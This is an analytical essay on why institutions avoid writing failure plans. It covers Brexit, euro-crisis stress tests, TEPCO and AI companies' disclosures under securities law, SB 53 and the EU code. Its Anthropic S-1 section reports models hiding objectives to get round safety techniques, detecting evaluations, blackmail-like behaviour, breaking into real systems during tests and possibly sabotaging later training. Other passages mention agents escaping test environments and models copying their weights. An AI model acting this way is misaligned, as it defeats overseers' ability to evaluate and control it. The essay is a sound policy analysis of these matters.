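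Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, made the argument about leaks at a hearing two weeks after the referendum on leaving the EU, transcribed in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016). He said that his own warnings about leaving had already been called scaremongering. If departments had prepared evidence of the likely consequences and it had become public, he said, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign". When the committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, called the lack of planning an oversight, Hammond replied that ministers had discussed the question before the campaign began and had decided against planning.

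Hammond's fear of leaks was reasonable. In 2019 a newspaper obtained Operation Yellowhammer, the government's assessment of what might go wrong if Britain left without an agreement. But the government's own publicity in 2016 weakens his argument. The Treasury published forecasts of the damage from leaving and put a banner warning of recession on its website, and the government spent £9.3 million on a leaflet to every household recommending a vote to remain. A leaked document about bad consequences would have added little. A calm, practical plan for leaving might have been more awkward because it would have suggested that leaving was manageable, though no minister gave that as a reason for not planning.

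*Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016) is the transcript of Letwin's evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 5 July. By then David Cameron had announced his resignation as prime minister, and Letwin was running a new unit to prepare for the exit. Letwin defended the decision not to plan by arguing that only the next prime minister could choose a negotiating strategy, and that nobody could have imposed an earlier plan on that person. This defence had nothing to do with leaks. Blunt replied that Cameron had promised before the vote to stay in office whatever the result. Two days later Sir Simon McDonald, the head of the Foreign Office, defended the same decision to the committee on the opposite assumption about who would be in charge. He said a referendum needed less preparation than a general election because the government was going to remain in place until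 2020.

Letwin's work also weakened his argument. He told the MPs that his unit was recruiting a team, gathering facts about matters such as tariffs on particular goods, and writing papers that set out options without recommending any. None of this depended on who became prime minister, so his officials could have done much of it in the spring.

Some British officials did consider the consequences of a Leave vote before the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, described their work that September in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* (2016). Parliament had required the government to publish papers on alternatives to EU membership and on the rights and obligations of members, so officials had studied Canada's trade deal and the rules of the World Trade Organization. In the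 last 28 days before the vote, while ministers were mostly away campaigning, senior officials also examined the Leave side's proposals. They held an away-day on the problems they would face the morning after a Leave vote, and discussed creating a separate trade department. Treasury officials took part. Heywood didn't think that David Cameron, the prime minister, knew about the away-day, and said that Cameron had no reason to know.

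Heywood refused to call any of this contingency planning, because there was no agreed version of leaving to plan for and his staff had not talked to the Leave campaign, although they would have talked to the opposition before an election. He also maintained that he had broken no instruction. Before the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, the civil service had done "zero work" on a vote for independence, under what he called a very clear and binding order. The 2016 ban was looser than that order, and looser than ministers had implied in public. Officials could think and gather facts as long as they did not produce a plan. Heywood told the MPs that they could require such work in future, as they had required the papers on alternatives.

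Parliament's committees were much harsher than Heywood. The Foreign Affairs Committee said in July 2016 that the failure to instruct key departments to plan "amounted to gross negligence". *Brexit* (Foster, 2016) reported the committee's view that the decision had worsened uncertainty at home and among Britain's partners, and had made the new government's task substantially harder. *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee* (Foster, 2016) reported that the joint committee on security strategy believed political interests had been put above national security. In April 2017, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee found no adequate reason for refusing to do what officials had done in 1975. It recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes of any future referendum and meet both campaigns beforehand. None of these critics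 and defenders was neutral, since Blunt and Bernard Jenkin, who chaired that committee, had both campaigned to leave, against the government they were judging, and Heywood was defending his own organisation.

The Treasury and the Bank of England did plan, and Heywood, Hammond and Letwin all credited them with keeping financial markets working after the vote. Elsewhere, officials had to build two departments from nothing. May (2016) reported in *Former Brexit minister Oliver Letwin* that Letwin admitted the government had no trade negotiators, because British experts in the field worked for the EU. The EU had handled Britain's trade talks for decades, so the ban did not cause this shortage, but a plan would have exposed it while there was still time to start recruiting.

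The ban probably deprived the government of some months of preparation and made the first weeks after the vote more confused. It is much harder to blame the ban for the years of deadlock that followed, which came mainly from politicians disagreeing about what kind of exit they wanted. No civil service plan could have settled that. Heywood thought that there was not much more he could usefully have done. *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"* (Foster, 2016) reports that Tom Scholar, the new head of the Treasury, also rejected an MP's suggestion that officials had done no significant work. Jenkin's committee suggested that proper planning would have spared Cameron from having to resign, but Letwin, who had discussed it with Cameron, did not believe that.

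The reluctance to plan continued after the government that ordered the ban had left office. In March 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee warned that it had seen no evidence of serious planning for the possibility that the talks would end without a deal, although ministers were threatening to walk away from a bad one. It said that repeating the earlier mistake would be "a serious dereliction of duty" (quoted in Regulation Tomorrow, 2017).

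### The euro crisis: soft tests and an unwritten plan

A bank stress test calculates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined recession or market fall. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. By the summer of 2010, investors were most worried that Greece or another euro country would fail to repay its debts, and European banks held large amounts of those countries' bonds.

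The Committee of European Banking Supervisors published its stress test of 91 banks in July 2010. The committee assumed that five-year Greek government bonds would fall in value by about 23 per cent, but applied such falls only to bonds that banks held for trading. Banks classed most of their government bonds as held until repayment, and these kept their full value unless a government defaulted. The committee assumed that no government would default, and officials justified this by pointing to the rescue fund that euro countries had just set up.

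The test counted losses only on bonds held for trading, so the choice of category made a large difference. A hypothetical bank with €10 billion of Greek bonds, €1 billion of them held for trading, would lose €2.3 billion if they all fell by 23 per cent, but only €230 million would appear in the test. With €3 billion of capital, the bank would have looked comfortable in the test, although the full loss would have left it with only €700 million.

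Only seven banks failed, and the supervisors put the total shortage of capital at €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, which set aside up to €35 billion for its banking system. The Irish banks had lost their money mainly on property loans, so the test's omission of a government default was not to blame. Their passes showed that the test was too lenient in other ways as well.

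The European Banking Authority, which replaced the earlier committee, ran a somewhat tougher test in 2011. It made banks set aside some money against weak governments' bonds, based on those governments' credit ratings, but it still did not model a government default. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion, according to the results published on 15 July. Six days later, euro-area leaders agreed that private investors should take losses on Greek debt. Those investors gave up more than half the face value of their bonds in the restructuring of March 2012.

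Several banks that had passed were soon in trouble:

- Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, was among the stronger performers, with capital of more than 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets in the bad scenario. Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue and break it up that October.
- Bankia, whose parent group passed narrowly, asked the Spanish state for another €19 billion in May 2012.
- Bank of Cyprus and Marfin Popular Bank, the two largest banks in Cyprus, passed and then lost more than €4 billion between them in the Greek restructuring. Marfin, by then called Laiki, closed in 2013.

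Leaving default out of the tests mattered more in some cases than in others. Bankia's losses came mostly from Spanish property. Dexia ran out of short-term funding, which a test of capital was not designed to measure, although its holdings of weak governments' bonds helped to scare lenders away. In Cyprus, the omitted Greek default caused much of the damage. Reckless lending in Greece also hurt the Cypriot banks, but a test that included a Greek default would have given Cyprus a direct warning about eight months before the loss.

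Officials had a serious reason for softening the tests. If a European authority had modelled a Greek default, investors might have taken it as a forecast and sold their bonds, and a bank that failed the test might have faced a run before anybody could give it more capital. But the 2011 test also made banks publish their holdings of government debt by country, and analysts used these figures to calculate the effects of a default themselves. The published passes then reassured only people who could not do that calculation. Later that year the authority valued government bonds at market prices and demanded more capital, and the reported capital shortfall rose from €2.5 billion to about €115 billion. Much of the increase came from the higher capital requirement. The banking system did not collapse after the figures were published, though critics complained that banks were meeting the new target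 by lending less.

Peter Spiegel's 2014 Financial Times article *Inside Europe's Plan Z* describes how officials secretly prepared for Greece to leave the euro. From early 2012, about two dozen people at the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund worked out how to rebuild the country's financial system if it left. They considered how to cut Greek banks off from the euro area's payment system, close cash machines and control the movement of money across borders. They also looked at how the United States had introduced a new currency in Iraq in 2003. They told no Greek officials about the plan, and to prevent leaks they never compiled it into a single document or exchanged emails about it.

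The danger that a plan would cause the event was greater here than in the other cases. If Greeks had learned that officials in Brussels were discussing the closure of cash machines, they would have had good reason to empty their accounts that day, and the banks could have failed within a week. Secrecy sometimes turned into lying. In May 2011, finance ministers met in Luxembourg to discuss Greece. During the meeting, the spokesman for Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the euro-area finance ministers, told reporters that no meeting was taking place.

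Because the group kept the plan off paper, nobody outside it could check the plan for mistakes, and a replacement member would have had little to read. The people who would have had to run Greek banks and print Greek money knew nothing about it. Greece stayed in the euro, so nobody knows how good the plan was. During another crisis in July 2015, Juncker, by then president of the Commission, announced that it had prepared for a Greek exit in detail. Officials had hidden the 2012 plan because news of it might cause a panic, but by 2015 they were bargaining hard with a new Greek government, and publicising a plan had become a way to apply pressure.

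### TEPCO before Fukushima

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers recalculated how high a tsunami could reach at Fukushima Daiichi. They used a 2002 government assessment that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the deep trench off Japan's Pacific coast. They found that the water could reach as high as 15.7 metres. TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for 5.7 metres, and the ground around four of its reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

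The engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. In July 2008 he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method before the company acted on the result. Asking for a second opinion was defensible, because the estimate rested on a disputed assumption and there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima itself. But the company added no protection while it waited, although it could have fitted watertight doors or kept spare generators and batteries on higher ground. It reported the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the site and knocked out almost all of its power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

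TEPCO at first maintained that it could not have expected such a large tsunami. But in October 2012 an internal reform task force, led by the company's president, concluded that TEPCO could have prepared better. The task force gave some reasons why the company had not added to its severe-accident measures, the equipment and procedures for use after normal safety systems have failed. Staff had feared that new measures would make local residents and the wider public think the existing plants unsafe, strengthen the opponents who were suing the company, and force it to shut reactors down until the new equipment was ready.

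TEPCO's written admission is unusually direct evidence that an institution censored its own planning. However, the task force was writing about severe-accident measures in general, and did not say that the same fears explained Muto's decision about the tsunami estimate. The company also had reason to appear contrite, because the government had taken control of it a few months earlier and it wanted permission to restart reactors elsewhere. But the admission could have helped people who were suing the company, so it is hard to dismiss as public relations.

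Japanese courts have struggled to decide how far these choices caused the disaster. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state did not owe evacuees compensation for its failure to regulate TEPCO more strictly. The majority reasoned that the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the 2008 estimate and that water flooded the site from a different direction, so a sea wall built to that estimate would probably not have prevented the accident. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required TEPCO to make its buildings watertight. The criminal courts acquitted the surviving executives, including Muto, in a case that ended in 2025.

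The majority's reasoning applies to a wall, but much less to severe-accident measures, which are meant for when the wall proves too low. Batteries and generators on a hill would have been useful whichever direction the water came from. The operator of Tokai No. 2, a nuclear plant farther down the coast, had been raising the wall around its seawater pumps after a new local tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished in March 2011 and one pump flooded, but enough equipment survived to cool the reactor. The wave there was far smaller, so the comparison shows only that acting on an uncertain estimate was possible and could help. TEPCO's caution about appearances probably made the accident worse, and without it the plant might have been damaged but avoided the three meltdowns.

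### What the cases have in common, and what they leave out

| Case | What the institution avoided | Whose reaction it feared | Harm from avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender studies, 1958 | Paying anyone to study an American surrender | Voters and the Soviet Union | None shown |
| Brexit, 2016 | Formal plans outside finance | Voters | Probably some months of delay |
| Euro crisis, 2010–12 | A default in the public tests; a written plan for Greek exit | Investors and depositors | Late repair of some banks, most clearly in Cyprus |
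| TEPCO, before 2011 | New measures for severe accidents | Residents, courts and regulators | Possibly very large, but disputed |

The officials who worked on Plan Z had the best reason for secrecy, since a leak could have caused a bank run, yet they did some of the most serious planning. TEPCO did not buy a generator, even though buying one would not have made a tsunami more likely. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. They suggest, however, that the danger of a leak seldom explains by itself why an institution has no plan, though it does explain why officials might keep a plan off email. For AI, the collapse of a company resembles a Greek exit because a leaked plan could help cause it, while losing control of a system is closer to a tsunami, which planning does not make more likely.

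In three of the cases, people inside the institution already had the awkward information. TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, British officials had worked through the trade options, and banks knew how many Greek bonds they held. But they lacked permission to treat the bad outcome as something the institution should prepare for, and publishing a plan would not automatically have given them that permission.

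British officials could study the alternatives to EU membership because Parliament had demanded papers on them, which supports the idea that an outside order to plan removes some of the embarrassment. The bank stress tests show the limits of compulsion. They were compulsory in practice and their results were public, but the authorities that designed them answered to governments with a strong interest in avoiding alarm, and the scenario left out the event that investors feared most. Regulators have since required large banks to file resolution plans for their own failure, and the question of who chooses the scenario applies to those plans too.

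These four cases are also a biased sample. People remember an avoided plan when the disaster happens, or when the avoidance itself becomes a scandal, as it did in the Senate. Suppose 1,000 institutions each decline to plan for some disaster, it strikes 20 of them, and a plan would have helped ten. Historians will write about the 20, and their readers may conclude that failing to plan does harm half the time, when it did harm in 1 per cent of all cases. That might still be far too much if one of the ten is Fukushima, but it has to be weighed against the cost of 1,000 plans.

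Some of the missing cases would be of institutions that did plan for failure. A plan that works quietly attracts little attention, and the Bank of England's preparations for the referendum are known mainly because ministers wanted a success to point to. Secret plans that nobody used may never come to light. The public learned of Plan Z two years late, because some of the people involved talked to a journalist. Until then, an outsider could have wrongly counted it as a case of no planning.

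## What disclosure law makes AI companies say

Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it must publish a registration document, the S-1, that describes what could go wrong for investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. California and the European Union have separate rules under which AI developers report on catastrophic risks. Companies have written a great deal about failure under these rules, which make them admit that bad outcomes could happen but rarely make them publish what they would do if one did.

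### How US law shapes an S-1

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, requires every S-1 to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would destroy the company.

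Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if an S-1 contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. Investors do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, but they can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

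Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, sells 500 million shares at $20 each, and a serious AI incident later cuts the share price to $12. If the S-1 was misleading about Larkfield's controls, the buyers could claim up to $8 a share, or $4 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Larkfield can show had other causes. Adding another paragraph of warnings to the S-1 would have taken a lawyer a few hours.

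The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies that already trade on the stock market a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. It shields a company if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the statements or if nobody can prove it knew the statements were false. The protection extends to management's plans for future operations, which would include much of a response plan. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors know least about the company and have no past forecasts to check. A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which judges may find that specific warnings stopped a hopeful forecast from misleading anyone. A federal appeals court used it in 1993 to dismiss a suit over bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned in detail that the casino might not earn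 enough to pay its debts. Lawyers therefore have good reason to put a warning next to every optimistic statement.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case over this wording, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California also let shareholders sue over it. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Another appeals court held in 2015, in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands*, that investors don't read a list of future risks as a report on the present. Both cases concerned periodic reports and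 a fraud rule that requires intent, but the argument that such warnings mislead is at least as dangerous for a company under Section 11, which doesn't require intent.

### Why the rules produce warnings and few plans

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule by staying silent on a subject, only by telling a misleading half-truth about it. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter, because a company can also be liable for leaving out facts that disclosure rules required it to state. But those rules require a company to disclose its risks, not what it would do if one of them came true.

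Larkfield's lawyers can therefore distinguish "Our safeguards may fail", which is true whatever happens, from "We can cut power to any datacentre within ten minutes", which is a claim about the present. If the switch has never worked, investors can sue over that claim. Larkfield can leave it out without breaking any rule, provided nothing else in the document suggests the switch works.

But liability can't be the whole explanation. If Larkfield had tested the switch and it worked, the threat of a lawsuit would make its claim more believable, much as the ban on lying made Grossman's apple seller believable. A company with a good plan ought to gain from publishing it under Section 11. A company that doesn't publish one may not have one, may want to keep details from attackers, or may have bankers who think it wouldn't make investors pay more for the shares. The S-1 alone does not show which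 explanation is right.

In 2022 the SEC proposed requiring public companies to say in their annual reports whether they had continuity and recovery plans for a cyberattack. After companies objected to the proposal's level of detail, the SEC dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2023. The rule does require companies to describe how they assess and manage cyber risk.

### Anthropic's filing

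Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made when it went public as Facebook (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Axios). The length alone means little. Quantinuum ranked second in the Axios comparison with 50,400 words, and it makes quantum computers, which are not generally seen as a threat to humanity. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) cites Jay Ritter, a professor who studies public offerings, as saying that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

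ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built and ran it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic added that the risk would be greatest if such systems were misused, weaponised or copied, or if they operated with a high degree of autonomy.

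Anthropic told investors that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, also quotes a passage on the company's growing use of its models to write code and do safety research, which could let a misaligned model interfere with the training of later ones. In an earlier draft, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models may realise that someone is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

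Because of the rule against presenting risks that have already occurred as hypothetical, Anthropic disclosed actual incidents in a document that investors could rely on in court. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. If it had warned only that a model might one day gain unauthorised access, it would have risked the same complaint that shareholders made against Facebook.

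Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists several related disclosures: uncapped promises to compensate other parties, rising costs for insuring directors and officers, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance had not fully covered. This supports the point that a developer can't be made to bear losses larger than everything it owns. But the warning only states the risk and leaves open who would pay once the insurance ran out.

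The filing contains warnings about all four outcomes. Besides loss of control, Anthropic warned that missing payments on its computing commitments could set off defaults elsewhere, and that it might fail to keep its models competitive. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. But none of the passages these journalists quote explains who would shut down a runaway model, or who would keep Anthropic's services running if it went bankrupt. Anthropic may have written such procedures but left them out of a document for investors.

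Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The warning shows that the company's lawyers had considered how candour could hurt it in court. It doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits has stopped anyone at Anthropic from writing a plan, because lawyers include many warnings out of habit.

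### The missing probability

The sentence about existential risk gives no probability, though senior people at Anthropic have given estimates publicly. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but judged current risks low.

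These are personal estimates, and Amodei's public statements are hard to reconcile. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Yet in a television interview that September he described the chance of things going wrong as "not all that high". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) treats the remark as an evasion, because the interviewer had asked whether Amodei believed that AI could kill everyone. So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Things can go wrong in many ways short of extinction, so one would expect Amodei to put the chance of things going wrong higher than 10 to 25 per cent. He may have become more optimistic, or he may not consider 10 per cent high.

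Companies have respectable reasons to leave a numerical estimate of existential risk from AI out of an S-1. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise that nobody has, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The law gives companies another reason. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. If Anthropic had given a figure of 15 per cent, investors could have asked what study produced it.

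Anthropic could have avoided that problem by reporting the fact that its chief executive had publicly given a range of 10 to 25 per cent, instead of stating an opinion. The sentence about existential risk attributes the concerns to people inside the company and to outside researchers, regulators and others, without naming anyone. An investor who read only that sentence would not learn that the chief executive was one of those who had raised them.

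Securities law also gives extinction less weight than most people would. Suppose an investor thinks a share would be worth $100 if humanity survived, and accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The share is then worth $90 to her, and losing a large customer could easily cost her as much. The calculation leaves out everyone else's death. Investors must also bring a Section 11 claim within three years of the offering at the latest, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A company that only wanted to avoid being sued would therefore worry more about a security breach next year than about a catastrophe in 2035.

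### Candour or understatement

Mills called Anthropic's S-1 "an unusually candid warning" about a business built on technology that may become increasingly difficult to control. Mowshowitz (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

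Mills and Mowshowitz use different standards. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, few if any of which have warned that their products might end humanity. Mowshowitz, who has long written about the danger of extinction from AI, compares the filing with what Anthropic's own staff say elsewhere. Both can be right. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts about how its models had behaved, which favours Mills, but it described the worst outcome in much weaker terms than its chief executive's own estimate, which favours Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for learning what Anthropic's leaders believe.

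Before Anthropic published its S-1, the industry website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap" subject for the company, because warnings helped set it apart from its rivals. Including them in a document that officers and directors must sign would be a harder test. The S-1 did include the warning, which is some evidence that the warning was more than marketing. It left out the probabilities, but perhaps only because nobody could support them with data.

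Chakravorti complains that the document covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. He found that Anthropic mentions over-reliance on AI once in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose their skills. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' interests against those of others, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wants it to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" as well. He has an interest in the idea because he runs a register of AI harms that such a statement could draw on, but he is right that an S-1's warnings are for people deciding whether to buy shares.

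Anthropic also did not disclose in the September draft how much it spent on safety research, according to The Straits Times. Earlier that month, the company had said publicly that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

Nobody outside OpenAI, its advisers and the SEC can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, because US companies may submit a draft S-1 confidentially and need not publish it until 15 days before they begin presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft, and OpenAI did the same a week later, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Anthropic's draft became public in October. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's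 chief executive, told Fortune that his company would not rush. OpenAI has since moved its offering to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI has presumably written risk factors, but they are still on the third rung of the ladder, written but secret, and the delay is not evidence of how frank they are.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its published filing to risk factors, or 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for Anthropic. SpaceX warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok could produce explicit or harmful content and attract regulators' attention. The company also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its AI business was likely to take up less of the document. The page counts can't show whether its executives worry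 less about catastrophe than Anthropic's do.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

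Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies and how it secures its models against theft. It must also cover how the company manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and it must explain how the company identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring.

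That last requirement comes closer to a response plan than anything in an S-1, but the company only has to describe its approach. Larkfield could write that an incident team would "assess the event and take proportionate action", and a regulator might find it hard to prove that this broke the law. The law also permits Larkfield to name the person who may cut the power, the evidence that person needs and the date of the last rehearsal. A published framework therefore ranks above a bare risk statement, but reaches the fifth rung only if the company chooses to give enough detail.

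Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and the reason, as far as they can without revealing the material itself, and keep the full version for five years. A redaction keeps the text from the public but shows that something was removed. In Dye's theory of disclosure, a company can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether it has any news. If a paragraph under the heading "incident response" is blacked out, outsiders can see that the company wrote something down and can ask why they can't read it.

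Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law does not cover these documents, so for the public they are on the third rung. Still, it is better that officials can question them than that only the company's lawyers read them.

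SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the Larkfield example, investors could claim up to $4 billion over a misleading S-1. A finance director who compared the two sums would spend far more on checking the S-1 than the safety framework, although the framework matters more to people who own no shares.

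### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

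Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory to the code must assess. Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model. The report has to explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much margin for error it has left, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. This last requirement goes much further than a risk factor does, because the company must say in advance what would prove it wrong. The company must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days if, for example, a model has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems.

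The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when, and as far as, needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summaries should include the main results and the measures the company took, but may omit the conditions that would overturn its reasoning.

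| Document | Who can read it | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Draft S-1 under confidential review | SEC staff | Written but secret |
| Risk factors in a public S-1 | Everyone | Risk statement |
| SB 53 safety framework | Everyone, apart from redactions | Above a risk statement; a response plan only if detailed enough |
| SB 53 summaries of internal-use risk | California officials | Written but secret |
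| Full EU frameworks and model reports | EU AI Office | Written but secret |
| Public summaries under the EU code | Everyone, where the code calls for them | Usually a risk statement with some account of protections |

California's SB 53 and the EU code make it hard for a large developer to avoid analysing loss of control or putting the analysis in writing. Without these rules, that would be the easiest way to avoid producing an awkward document. Neither requires a developer to say who would run its models after a bankruptcy, what it would do if a government took it over, or how it would behave if it fell hopelessly behind a rival. The S-1 covers those three outcomes only as risks to shareholders, and a developer that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to file one.

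## What leaks and resignations show about private planning

Disclosure laws leave the most detailed accounts of AI failure with regulators or inside the companies, so the public learns about private planning mainly from leaked documents, insiders who talk to journalists, and staff who resign and explain why. In 2025 and 2026 these sources revealed much about how AI companies and the US government handle political embarrassment, but very little about what either would do in an emergency.

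### The "day after" exercises

The executives in the Axios story of 9 October 2026 expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Curi writes that it could begin with a swarm of AI agents breaking out of a company's internal test environment, or with an outsider finding a harmful use for a model that is already available. Scenario planning is common in business and the military, but in her account these exercises differ because many leading AI researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable. Many insiders told her they expected one within six to twelve months.

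The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. They expected this to be difficult, because Congress is ageing and out of touch with AI, and because slowing datacentre construction could hurt an already fragile economy. Anyone can also download capable models whose developers have released the weights, and no law can recall those copies. The executives thought regulation had no chance of passing before a catastrophe, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after one, so they were in a hurry to educate members of Congress.

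Curi cites no document and names none of the planners. An OpenAI spokesperson gave the only company statement, saying that "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that OpenAI does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that it holds exercises, but not that any of them concerned a public revolt. Within hours, Wilkins (2026) dropped that distinction in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, writing in Futurism that executives were starting to workshop "standard operating procedures" for a revolt and comparing the exercises to Pentagon war games. Curi had reported no written procedures, and had mentioned the Pentagon only to show how ordinary scenario planning is.

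Her story is fair evidence that AI companies plan for the political aftermath of a disaster, but it is almost no help in judging whether they also have response plans for the disaster itself. A company that has rehearsed its testimony to Congress may also have a tested procedure for cutting off runaway agents, and people discussing politics with a reporter would have had little reason to mention it. OpenAI's statement is vague enough to cover technical drills too.

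Still, the emphasis on politics is to be expected given the gap between private and social value. A developer keeps much of the benefit of a law written to suit it, so a company that had to choose where to spend its executives' time would probably start with Congress.

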